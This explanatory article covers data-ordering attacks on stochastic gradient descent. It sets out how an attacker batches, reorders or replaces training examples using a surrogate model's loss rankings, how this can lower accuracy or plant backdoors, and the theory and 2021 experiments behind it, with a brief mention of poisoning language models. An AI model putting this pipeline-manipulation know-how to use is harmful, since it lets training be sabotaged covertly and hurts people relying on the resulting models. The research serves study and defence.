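# Data-ordering attacks on stochastic gradient descent

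## What is a data-ordering attack?

A data-ordering attack interferes with the training of a machine-learning model by changing how the training examples are grouped and ordered, without altering the examples or their labels. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model slightly after each small group of examples and relies on the groups being chosen at random. An attacker who chooses the groups instead can make the finished model less accurate or slow its training. An attacker who can also repeat some examples and omit others can implant hidden behaviour.

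Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, presented at NeurIPS in December 2021. They started from the observation that SGD assumes random sampling, but hardly anyone tests or enforces the randomness.

### How training uses random batches

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written together as θ. The loss measures the network's error. For an image classifier, the loss on one labelled photograph is small when the network assigns a high probability to the right label and large when it does not. The loss on the whole training set, L(θ), is the average over all the examples, and training is a search for parameters that make it small. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers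 the loss.

Computing the gradient over a large dataset for every such step would cost too much, so SGD computes it on a batch, a small group of examples (32, 64 or 128 in the 2021 experiments). If the training set divides into N batches, and L̂ₖ is the average loss on batch k, the update rule is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat L_k(\theta_k)$$

The learning rate, η, scales the length of each step. One pass through all N batches is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs; the 2021 image experiments ran for 100 or 200. Many programs also add momentum, which carries a fraction of each step over into the next, so a batch keeps affecting the parameters after its own step.

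The justification for using a batch in place of the whole set is a short calculation. Suppose the program picks the batch for a given step uniformly at random, so that each of the N batches has probability 1/N. The expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat L_{i}(\theta)\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \hat L_i(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$$

The first equality is the definition of an expected value. The second holds because the loss on the whole set is the average of the batch losses, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So the gradient of a uniformly random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the whole set, meaning it is correct on average, though a single batch's gradient can be far off.

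Suppose a model with a single parameter is trained on eight correctly labelled photographs, four of cats (C1 to C4) and four of dogs (D1 to D4). At the parameter's current value, the gradients of the individual losses are 4, 2, 3 and 3 for the cats and −1, −3, −2 and −2 for the dogs. The true gradient is the mean of all eight, 0.5, so a correct step lowers the parameter slightly. Suppose a shuffle pairs C1 with D3, D1 with C4, C2 with D2, and D4 with C3. The four batch gradients are 1, 1, −0.5 and 0.5. They average 0.5, as they would under any pairing, but the batch of C2 and D2 moves the parameter in the wrong direction. A batch of C1 and C3 would have had a gradient of 3.5, seven times the true one. Under random order, such errors tend to cancel.

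In practice, programs usually use random reshuffling instead of picking each batch independently. At the start of every epoch, the program shuffles the examples and cuts the list into consecutive batches, so each example appears exactly once. This weakens the equation a little, because the early batches of an epoch determine what remains for the last one, although every grouping is equally likely before the epoch begins. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, reshuffling is off by default and the user turns it on with one setting, according to the documentation of its data-loading module, *torch.utils.data*.

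The randomness comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same sequence, which lets researchers repeat a run, and the developers of PyTorch recommend giving the data loader its own generator for that purpose. But as Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) point out in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, anyone who obtains the seed can derive everything that follows from it, including the batch order. Knowing the order gives an attacker less power than choosing it, but both start with the generator.

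### An attacker who leaves the data alone

Before 2021, research on corrupting a model during training dealt mostly with altering the data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still defines data poisoning as an attack that inserts or modifies training samples. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this older method with an attacker who adds a red pixel above every tank in a set of photographs, so that the trained model mistakes other objects under a red pixel for tanks. The red pixel is a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor.

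Language models are still vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted malicious documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents they needed barely changed as the training text grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even when there are few such documents, they are in the dataset, and someone who knew what to look for could find them.

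A data-ordering attacker interferes with how training data is batched, without inserting or modifying any samples. The attacker could do this through several pieces of software or hardware between the stored files and the update rule. NIST's list of attacker capabilities does not exactly cover this. "Source code control", where NIST gives the random number generator as an example of what an attacker might alter, fits better than "training data control", which covers inserting and modifying samples.

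In April 2021, Shumailov and colleagues illustrated the idea with a thought experiment, without measurements, on Light Blue Touchpaper (2021), the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. A company wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system but also wants to be able to show that its training data were fair. It could assemble data representative of the whole population, then begin training on ten rich men and ten poor women from that set, so that what the model learned first would bias it. They also drew a broader claim from their paper, that an attacker can poison or backdoor a model without adding adversarial samples, contrary to what people had assumed.

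Curriculum learning researchers had already studied how to schedule examples so that a model learns better, for instance by presenting easy ones first, and core-set researchers had looked for small subsets that could stand in for a full dataset. Shumailov and colleagues used these ideas to look for schedules that harm the model instead. They note that anti-curriculum learning, an existing approach that presents hard examples first, is especially close to their reordering attack.

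*Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data (2023)*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that someone who can get in and change the order of the data should be able to change the data too, which raises doubt about whether this attacker needs a separate name. A reader replied with the example of a model trained on Wikipedia. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but edits extensive enough to spoil a model would be easy to notice. Changing the order in which a program collects the pages would pass the obvious checks that every intended page is present and that no others are. I think the objection is right about an intruder with full control of the training machine, who has cruder and stronger options. It applies less to someone who has narrower access or expects the data to be audited afterwards.

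### Reordering, reshuffling and replacement

Shumailov and colleagues give their attacker three different powers. The table shows how they differ by listing one epoch on the eight photographs under each power, along with the batch gradients at the parameter's starting value.

| Power | One epoch, in batches of two | Batch gradients | Average | Use of each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random shuffle) | C1 D3, D1 C4, C2 D2, D4 C3 | 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | once |
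| Batch reordering | D1 C4, C1 D3, D4 C3, C2 D2 | 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | once |
| Batch reshuffling | C1 C3, C4 C2, D1 D3, D4 D2 | 3.5, 2.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 0.5 | once |
| Batch replacement | C1 C3, C1 C4, C1 C2, C1 D2 | 3.5, 3.5, 3, 0.5 | 2.625 | C1 four times; D1, D3 and D4 never |

In batch reordering, the attacker keeps the four batches that the shuffle produced and changes only their order. Every batch in the example still holds one cat and one dog. There are 24 possible orders.

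Batch reshuffling lets the attacker regroup the photographs as well, still using each one exactly once. All the cats can now come before all the dogs. The number of possible epochs rises to 2,520, and the gradient of an individual batch can differ much more from the true gradient.

In the 2021 paper, reshuffling means ranking all the individual examples and cutting the ranked list into new batches, as the algorithm in the appendix shows. The paper's text is slightly confusing because it describes reshuffling as changing the order of data points "inside batches". Taken literally, that would have no effect, since SGD averages over each batch and the average does not depend on the order of the examples.

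In batch replacement, the attacker does not have to use every example exactly once per epoch. The attacker can fill each batch with any genuine examples, so some may repeat and others may never appear. The toy set has 614,656 possible epochs even if no photograph may occur twice in the same batch.

The fourth column of the table shows the important difference between replacement and the other two attacks. Reordering and reshuffling only permute the data, so at a fixed parameter value they add up the same eight numbers and cannot change the average gradient over the epoch. They do harm only because the parameter changes after every batch, which makes each gradient depend on the steps before it. Replacement can change the average itself. In the example, it raises the average from 0.5 to more than 2.5, in favour of C1 and against the dogs.

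"Ordering" is therefore a loose name for the whole family. A run that uses C1 four times and never uses three of the dogs is, in effect, training on a different dataset, even if every photograph in it is authentic. Shumailov and colleagues describe their backdoors as the result of changing the data order, but their method is replacement. An attacker limited to permutations is a weaker adversary, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Counting how often each example was used in training would expose heavy replacement but would not reveal reordering or reshuffling.

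A later paper, *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes more carefully between an "order-only" attacker, who may rearrange existing examples, and a poisoning attacker, who may add synthetic ones to a set that the victim then shuffles. Its order-only attacker moves up to 100 chosen images to the front of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits and leaves the rest in place behind them, so the attack is a pure permutation. This changed accuracy by only about one percentage point after five epochs, and each condition was run once.

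### Goals and knowledge

Shumailov and colleagues divide the attacker's goals into integrity and availability, two computer security terms that they warn they use in an unusual sense. An integrity attack either stops the model from learning its intended task, which lowers its accuracy, or forces it to learn something extra, such as a backdoor. An availability attack makes training take longer or wipes out progress that the model then has to make again. Prabhu and colleagues add the goal of making the model perform worse for some groups of people than for others.

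Other writers define the types of attack differently, which makes results harder to compare. NIST defines an availability attack as one that disrupts people's timely and reliable access to a system's services. Li and colleagues call theirs an availability attack but measure it mainly by lost test accuracy, which would be a loss of integrity under the 2021 definitions.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has access to the victim model and can compute its loss on any example directly. The order-only attacker of Li and colleagues is white-box. It chooses each image for the front of the training order by starting from a copy of the victim's initial parameters and trying the candidates one by one.

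A black-box attacker has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. Shumailov and colleagues therefore have the attacker train a surrogate model alongside the victim model. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the batches through unchanged, records every example and trains the surrogate on the same batches. From the second epoch on, the attacker sorts the recorded examples or batches by the surrogate's loss on them and feeds the victim from the sorted list, while continuing to train the surrogate. The surrogate can be much weaker than the victim. Shumailov and colleagues used LeNet-5, a far smaller network, against the image classifier ResNet-18, and reported that black-box reshuffling worked as well as the white-box version.

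However, "black-box" understates what this attacker can see and do. In NIST's usage, the term suggests an outsider who can at most query a finished system. The ordering attacker sees the entire training set as it goes past and chooses what the model receives next. By NIST's definitions, I would call this closer to a grey-box attack, in which the attacker has partial knowledge.

### Comparison with other training-time attacks

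The 2021 paper compares its reordering, reshuffling and replacement attacks with four earlier attacks. It reports that its attacks don't require the attacker to know the dataset or the model, and that they aren't limited to one particular model. It also reports that they don't change the dataset, add data to it, or add perturbations to existing examples.

The most similar attack is adversarial initialisation, in which the attacker tampers with the model's starting parameters. It also leaves the data unchanged, but it requires knowledge of the model and is specific to it. BadNets, a 2017 attack that stamps a trigger onto training images, requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker has to know the dataset and alter it. Another attack uses triggers that vary from image to image, and "Poison Frogs" uses subtly altered images with correct labels. According to the comparison, both require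 knowledge of the dataset and the model, and both change the data by perturbing examples.

These criteria favour the data-ordering attack because none of them covers whether the attacker needs access to the training process while it runs. An ordering attacker needs that access, whereas a BadNets attacker could publish a tampered dataset and wait for someone to download it. The "no" under dataset knowledge means no knowledge in advance, since the attacker collects the data during the first epoch. Under replacement, the claim that the dataset does not change is true of the files on disk but not of the mixture of examples that the model trains on. The entry on model specificity has better support, because the authors ran the same loss-sorting method, with different surrogates, against two image classifiers and a classifier of news articles, though the amount of harm varied a great deal between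 them.

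## Why does the order of the data change what a network learns?

Each batch changes the parameters before the next one is used, so training on batch A and then batch B produces slightly different final parameters than training on B and then A.

### Expanding one epoch

Let g_k be the gradient of batch k at θ₁, the parameters at the start of the epoch. Let H_k be the batch's Hessian at the same point, the table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. With a single parameter, the Hessian is one number, the curvature of the loss. Adding up the N updates of an epoch gives

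$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla \hat L_j(\theta_j)$$

By the time batch j arrives, the earlier batches have moved the parameters by roughly −η times the sum of their gradients. A small move changes a gradient by the Hessian times the move, so

$$\nabla \hat L_j(\theta_j) \approx g_j - \eta\, H_j \sum_{k<j} g_k$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

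The term in η is a sum, so it is the same in any order. In the η² term, each pair of batches contributes the Hessian of the later batch times the gradient of the earlier one, and swapping the two batches changes this product. The last symbol stands for the remaining terms, which grow no faster than N³η³. Shumailov and colleagues took this expansion from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) and designed their attack to target the η² term.

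In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, and trains on two batches. Batch A has the loss ½(θ−1)², which is smallest at θ = 1. Batch B has the loss 2(θ+1)², which is smallest at θ = −1 and curves four times as sharply. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. At that point, the gradients are −1 for A and 4 for B, and the Hessians are 1 and 4.

With A first, the parameter moves from 0 to 0.1, where B's gradient is 4.4 instead of 4, and the second step ends at −0.34. With B first, the parameter moves to −0.4, where A's gradient is −1.4 instead of −1, and the second step ends at −0.26. The first-order term alone would put both runs at −0.3. The η² term adds 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 when A comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04 when B does, which accounts for the gap of 0.08. The formula is exact here because the losses are quadratic and there are only two steps.

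For any two batches, the difference between the two orders is

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2 \left( H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B \right) + O(\eta^3)$$

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves this as a lemma for sufficiently smooth losses, and *Commutator Memory* (2026) uses it to analyse training that alternates between two domains of data.

A random shuffle makes A-before-B and B-before-A equally likely, so on average the pair contributes half the sum of the two products. By the product rule, this equals ½η² times the gradient of g_A·g_B, the dot product of the two batch gradients. Random order therefore moves the parameters slightly towards places where the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, a side effect that researchers call implicit regularisation. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) cites a result by Beneventano that each order of the same data has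 its own regulariser. An attacker who fixes the order replaces the average effect of random shuffling with one they have chosen.

All of this assumes plain SGD. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) notes that state stored between steps, such as momentum, can make order matter even in the η term, and *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) studies this effect. With a momentum of 0.9, the example above ends at −0.25 when A comes first and at −0.62 when B comes first, a gap of 0.37 instead of 0.08. By the end of the second step, the first batch's gradient has been applied with a total weight of 1.9 and the second batch's with a weight of 1. Among the main accuracy experiments of 2021, only the news classifier used SGD without momentum, so the expansion probably leaves out part of the effect of order in the image experiments.

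### A bound for biased batches

The expansion describes a single epoch. Shumailov and colleagues also adapt a standard argument about a whole run. Suppose the loss is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. If step k uses batch i_k, then

$$L(\theta_{k+1}) \le L(\theta_k) - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla \hat L_{i_k}(\theta_k) + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2} \big\| \nabla \hat L_{i_k}(\theta_k) \big\|^2$$

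Write b_k for the bias, the expected batch gradient minus the full gradient, which is zero for uniformly random batches. Summing over t steps and rearranging gives

$$\min_{k \le t} \mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{L(\theta_1) - L^*}{\eta t} + \frac{\beta \eta}{2} G^2 - \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla L(\theta_k) \cdot b_k \big]$$

Here L* is the lowest possible loss and G² is the average squared length of the batch gradients. (The last line of the paper's derivation drops a gradient sign from the final term.) The left side measures how close the run came to a flat point of the loss, where training could stop. Longer training shrinks the first term on the right, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second.

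The attacker enlarges the third term by choosing batches whose gradients deviate from the full gradient in the opposite direction, which makes the dot product negative. Shumailov and colleagues point out that this term has no obvious dependence on η or t. Finding the best batches would require computing a great many gradients, so they sort by loss instead, reasoning that badly predicted examples have large gradients and well predicted ones have gradients near zero. Sorting by loss is a rough way to enlarge the term, because the loss indicates a gradient's length but not its direction.

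The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large right-hand side allows for bad training but doesn't prove that it happens. An attacker who can only reorder the data also cannot choose the biases freely. At fixed parameters, the deviations within an epoch sum to zero under any permutation, as 3, 2, −2 and −3 do for the reshuffled photographs. They fail to cancel exactly only because the parameters move between batches, and the size of that movement is proportional to η. So for this attacker, the third term does depend on the learning rate.

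Replacement removes this restriction. An attacker who supplies the dogs D2 and D4 at every step gets a gradient of −2.5 and a deviation of −3 each time. Near the starting point, this adds 1.5 to the third term per step, no matter how small η is.

### When sorting is sure to increase the order-dependent term

An appendix to the 2021 paper contains a theorem about the η² term for a model with one parameter. The theorem assumes that the batch gradients are drawn independently from one distribution with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ. It also assumes that the second derivative of each batch's loss is a function of that batch's gradient and lies between two positive numbers, m and M.

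Because the mean gradient is positive, a correct step lowers θ. The η² term is positive and pushes θ back up, which cancels part of the progress. The attacker wants to make it as large as possible and does so by sorting the batches from the highest gradient to the lowest, so that the earlier batch in every pair has the larger gradient. The proof compares two averages over pairs:

- In random order, the average product of the later batch's curvature and the earlier batch's gradient is at most μM.
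- In sorted order, it is at least m(μ + σK), where K is the expected value of the larger of two random draws, counted in standard deviations above the mean.

Sorting is therefore certain to increase the term when the second quantity is at least as large as the first, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \frac{1}{K}\left( \frac{M}{m} - 1 \right)$$

The printed theorem multiplies the right-hand side by K, but the inequality in its proof implies dividing by K. For normally distributed gradients, K is 1/√π, about 0.56, and the condition becomes σ/μ ≥ √π(M/m − 1), which the paper gives correctly. If the curvature varies between batches by a factor of two, the standard deviation has to be at least 1.77 times the mean.

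Reshuffling leaves more variation between batch gradients than reordering does. Reordering sorts batches that are already random mixtures of examples. Averaging the gradients of B random examples divides the standard deviation by √B and leaves the mean unchanged, so for batches of 32 the ratio σ/μ falls by a factor of about 5.7. Reshuffling puts examples with similar gradients into the same batch, so averaging them removes little of the spread.

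In the photograph example, the individual gradients have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.6, which is 5.2 times the mean. If the gradients were normally distributed with that spread, sorting single examples would meet the condition as long as the curvature varied by no more than a factor of 3.9. For random batches of 32, the standard deviation would be only 0.92 times the mean, and sorting the batches would meet the condition only if the curvature varied by no more than a factor of about 1.5. This is consistent with the 2021 experiments, in which reshuffling reduced the models' accuracy far more than reordering did.

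The theorem's assumptions are strong. A network has millions of parameters, so its gradient is a long list of numbers and "highest gradient first" has no single meaning. Batches that divide up a finite dataset are not quite independent. The second derivative of a neural network's loss can be negative, which the theorem excludes. The conclusion concerns the size of one term in the limit of small steps, which is not enough to support the paper's claim that an attacker "can break learning" by changing the order. Even so, the condition does seem to become easier to meet late in training, because near a minimum the full gradient approaches zero while the gradients of individual batches usually do not, so σ/μ grows.

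### A test on a straight line

Shumailov and colleagues also tried sorting on a two-parameter problem. They generated points from y = 2x + 17 with normal noise of variance 1 and fitted a line by SGD, minimising the squared error. With random order and one point per batch, the line settled at the best fit. With the points sorted by error, the slope and intercept kept oscillating around their best values over five million iterations, and the average loss stayed far above that of the random run. When they raised the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁵, the intercept swung much more widely. When they used batches of four and controlled only the order of the batches, the oscillations died down and the line reached the best fit.

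They concluded that the weakness comes from the optimisation process, not from the large number of parameters in a neural network. That is a fair reading, because the squared error of a straight-line fit has only one minimum. The effect of the learning rate η deserves as much attention. Oscillations that grow with η should also shrink with it, and optimisation theory gives some guarantees that they do.

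### What limits an attacker who can only permute

Mathematicians had studied bad orders before anyone proposed using them as an attack. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, mainly wanted to explain why honest shuffling works so well. Their appendix also covers training that repeats one fixed order in every epoch, and they note that an adversary might have chosen that order. Suppose each batch loss is β-smooth and curves upwards by at least α everywhere, a property called strong convexity, and suppose η is at most 1/β. After T epochs,

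$$\|\theta_T - \theta^*\|^2 \le (1-\eta\alpha)^{NT}\, \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2 \beta N^2 \sigma_*^2}{\alpha}$$

where θ* is the minimum and σ*² is the average squared batch gradient there. The first term vanishes as training goes on. The second is what a bad order can cost. It contains N², where the corresponding bound for random orders contains N, but it falls with the square of the learning rate.

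In the two-batch example, the average loss is lowest at −0.6. Repeating A then B for many epochs at η = 0.1 brings the end-of-epoch parameter to about −0.739, and repeating B then A brings it to about −0.565. At η = 0.01 the parameter settles at −0.613 and −0.597 respectively, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the errors about eleven times smaller. The bound is loose here, since it allows an error of 0.64 at η = 0.1 and the worse order produces 0.14. A then B ends closer to the minimum than B then A after one epoch, but further from it after many.

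An attacker who sorts by current loss changes the order from epoch to epoch. Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, restate the bound so that it holds for any choice of permutation in each epoch, with a suitably tuned learning rate. This kind of argument also applies when the examples are regrouped into new batches every epoch, provided the batch losses still add up to the same total. However, regrouping raises the noise level in the bound from that of random batches towards that of individual examples.

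Bad orders are rare. In experiments with logistic regression, Mishchenko and colleagues saw a dramatic difference between a fixed unshuffled order and random ones. They then sampled 500,000 random permutations of one dataset and judged the probability of drawing an order as bad as the unshuffled one to be negligible. Honest training that shuffles at random is therefore unlikely to use a bad order, but an attacker can choose one deliberately.

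A running total helps show what makes an order bad. After each batch, the total grows by the difference between that batch's gradient and the full gradient, all measured at the start of the epoch. Li, Lyu and Liu (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations*, separate the η² term into a part that helps training and an error that depends on order, and they show that the largest magnitude of this total limits the error. For the photographs, the total runs 0.5, 1, 0, 0 under the random shuffle and 0.5, 1, 1, 0 under the reordering. Under reshuffling it runs 3, 5, 3, 0. All three return to zero, as the total must for any permutation. If the attacker supplies D2 and D4 every time, it runs −3, −6, −9, −12 and does not return to zero.

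*On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* (Koloskova, Doikov and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which half the losses are ½(θ−1)² and the other half are ½(θ+1)². With 100 losses, the total reaches 50 when one half comes before the other and never exceeds 1 when they alternate. The paper's results also cover the extreme case of replacement, in which SGD uses the same function at every step. The following table leaves out constants and logarithms, and uses δ for the largest distance between any batch gradient and the full gradient.

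| Order of the batches | Largest running total | Squared gradient that can remain after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Random in every epoch | about √N·δ | η²β²Nδ² |
| Any permutation in every epoch | at most Nδ | η²β²N²δ² |
| One batch repeated for ever | grows at every step | δ², whatever η is |

The first two rows also hold for non-convex losses if η is below roughly 1/(βN). In theory, a defender who can train for long enough can therefore make the harm from permutations as small as desired by lowering the learning rate. Lowering it does not give the same protection against replacement, because the attacker has changed which loss the run minimises.

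### Why deep learning may fall outside the guarantees

Real training rarely uses such small learning rates. In their 2021 CIFAR-100 experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.1. The 50,000 photographs, in batches of 32, made 1,563 batches per epoch. The non-convex guarantee of Mishchenko and colleagues for an arbitrary fixed order requires η to be at most 1/(√8·Nβ). At this learning rate, β could be no more than about 0.002, whereas batch B in the two-step example has a curvature of 4. The expansion of the epoch identifies the mechanism correctly, but it cannot predict where an epoch of this length ends, because its successive terms grow by a factor of about ηNβ, and ηN here is 156.

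Koloskova and colleagues relax the condition by analysing chunks of about 1/(βη) steps instead of whole epochs. A chunk is roughly the time the parameters take to move far enough for the gradients to change substantially. This allows learning rates up to about 1/(12β), however many batches there are. But at these larger rates, the noise term for a fixed worst-case order is N times what it is when SGD draws every batch independently at random, or 1,563 times in the CIFAR-100 example, so the guarantee does not rule out a great deal of damage.

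The number of epochs also matters. Approaching the minimum in T epochs requires a learning rate η of around 1/(αNT), while controlling the error within an epoch requires η below about 1/(βN). Both conditions can hold only if T is at least the condition number κ = β/α, which measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. With κ = 10,000 and 100 epochs, the learning rate needed for progress is 100 times the largest safe one. Kim and colleagues argue that neural networks typically have large κ and that large language models in particular train for few epochs.

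They also prove that bad orders can do much worse in this regime. Once T exceeds κ and all the losses are convex, the worst order is slower than random reshuffling by a factor of N. With fewer epochs, they construct strongly convex losses for which the parameters move around a regular polygon and get no closer to the minimum at its centre. If some of the individual losses are non-convex, the remaining error can grow exponentially with κ/T, up to a limit set by the distance from the start to the minimum. In their experiment with that construction, the error rose sharply under the fixed order, while randomly shuffled runs stayed stable. These examples rule out a general guarantee at practical learning rates, but they are artificial problems with two to four parameters and are not evidence that an ordinary network would behave as badly.

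Every bound for permutations also depends on the batch losses adding up to the same total however the attacker groups the examples. Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, breaks this assumption. It rescales each example's internal values using the mean and variance of its batch, so the output for a photograph depends on which others are in the batch. Wu, Yun and Sra (2023), in *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, prove that a simple linear network with batch normalisation, trained on one fixed shuffle, converges to the minimum of a distorted loss specific to that shuffle. In some of their experiments the training loss diverged, but it did not when they removed batch normalisation, and reshuffling at random every epoch made training much more stable.

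Reordering keeps the batches intact, so it doesn't change this distortion, whereas reshuffling lets the attacker choose it. ResNets contain batch normalisation, so the gap between the two attacks on image models may come partly from this distortion and not only from the difference in σ. Running both attacks on the same network with and without batch normalisation would separate the two explanations.

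Even where the guarantees hold, they ensure only that the gradient of the training loss becomes small. If the loss is strongly convex, a small gradient means the model is close to the only minimum. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the order of the data can influence which one training reaches. Models at different low points may fit the training set equally well but behave differently on new data. In some of the 2021 reordering runs, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed above 99%, and a bound on the training loss could not have ruled this out.

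## How much can reordering degrade or slow training?

The main evidence is still a set of 2021 experiments in which Shumailov and colleagues attacked two image classifiers and a text classifier. Reshuffling reduced the image classifiers' accuracy to almost chance. Reordering seemed to lower it by 10 to 25 percentage points, but nearly all of that loss disappeared when the attacker used fresh data in every epoch, so reordering probably didn't cause most of it.

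### Ranking the data by loss

The attack needs a program that sits between the stored data and the model and decides which batch the model receives next. It has five steps:

1. During the first epoch, the attacker passes every batch to the victim unchanged, keeps a copy and trains the surrogate on it.
2. At the start of each later epoch, the attacker computes the surrogate's loss on every stored item. For reordering, an item is a whole batch. For reshuffling, it is a single example.
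3. The attacker sorts the items by loss and arranges them according to one of four policies.
4. Whenever the training program requests a batch, the attacker fetches the honest one, throws it away and supplies the next batch from the arranged list.
5. The attacker trains the surrogate on that same batch, so that its losses keep roughly in step with the victim's.

The ranking goes out of date quickly because the attacker computes it once per epoch, while both models change after every batch. Computing it takes only one extra pass over the data with a small network.

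The low-high policy presents items in order of increasing loss, and high-low presents them in order of decreasing loss. Oscillating inward alternates between the two ends of the list sorted by loss and works towards the middle. Oscillating outward starts in the middle and alternates towards the ends.

Suppose the surrogate's losses on eight examples are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.9 and 3.0, and each batch holds two examples. If the honest shuffle pairs 0.1 with 1.9, 0.3 with 3.0, 0.2 with 1.2 and 0.5 with 0.8, the batches have average losses of 1.0, 1.65, 0.7 and 0.65. An attacker who can only reorder batches can change the order of these averages but not their values.

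| Policy | Reshuffling: losses of the examples in each batch | Reshuffling: batch losses | Reordering: batch losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-high | 0.1, 0.2; 0.3, 0.5; 0.8, 1.2; 1.9, 3.0 | 0.15, 0.4, 1.0, 2.45 | 0.65, 0.7, 1.0, 1.65 |
| High-low | 3.0, 1.9; 1.2, 0.8; 0.5, 0.3; 0.2, 0.1 | 2.45, 1.0, 0.4, 0.15 | 1.65, 1.0, 0.7, 0.65 |
| Oscillating inward | 3.0, 1.9; 0.1, 0.2; 1.2, 0.8; 0.3, 0.5 | 2.45, 0.15, 1.0, 0.4 | 1.65, 0.65, 1.0, 0.7 |
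| Oscillating outward | 1.2, 0.8; 0.5, 0.3; 3.0, 1.9; 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.4, 2.45, 0.15 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.65, 0.65 |

Every row uses each example once and has an average batch loss of 1.0. The largest batch loss is about 16 times the smallest under reshuffling but only 2.5 times under reordering. With batches of 32, the ratio under reordering would be even smaller.

The attack also depends on the surrogate. Shumailov and colleagues tried many combinations of optimiser settings and concluded that the attack works well as long as the surrogate learns something, does not converge straight away and has a large enough learning rate. If the surrogate had already fitted every example, all the losses would be near zero, and sorting by loss would give the attacker little information.

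### Accuracy under attack

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 training images. AG News is a set of news articles sorted into four topics. The victims and surrogates were as follows:

| Benchmark | Victim | Surrogate | Victim's optimiser | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | LeNet-5 | Adam, learning rate 0.1 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | SGD, learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.3 | 200 |
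| AG News | averaged word vectors and three layers | one layer | SGD, learning rate 0.1, no momentum | 50 |

Adam is a variant of SGD that rescales the step separately for each parameter. All three surrogates were much weaker than their victims, so Shumailov and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Every attack had two versions. In the main runs, the attacker recorded the first epoch and replayed those recordings for the rest of training. In the second version, reported only in the appendix, the attacker resampled the data in every epoch. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for batches of 32, with the range across the four policies.

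| Condition | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, recorded data | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, resampled data | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling, recorded data | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Reshuffling, resampled data | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on AG News. The reshuffled CIFAR-10 runs did worse than the table suggests, because its figures come from each run's best epoch. For those runs, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing and the data arrived in random order. The 26–31% accuracies therefore reflect one epoch of normal training. In almost every later epoch, the attack reduced the classifier to about the level of random guessing.

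Reordering had almost no effect on the news classifier. Across four policies and three batch sizes, accuracy on recorded data changed by between −1.1 and +1.6 points, and it rose in eight of the twelve runs. Three of the four reshuffling policies lowered accuracy by 25 to 34 points at a batch size of 32. The fourth, oscillating inward, lowered it by less than two points. This may be because oscillating inward ends each epoch on batches of middling loss, so the evaluated model had just trained on fairly typical articles, whereas oscillating outward ends on the most extreme batches. Oscillating inward did not limit the damage in this way on CIFAR-10.

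### How much of the loss came from the order?

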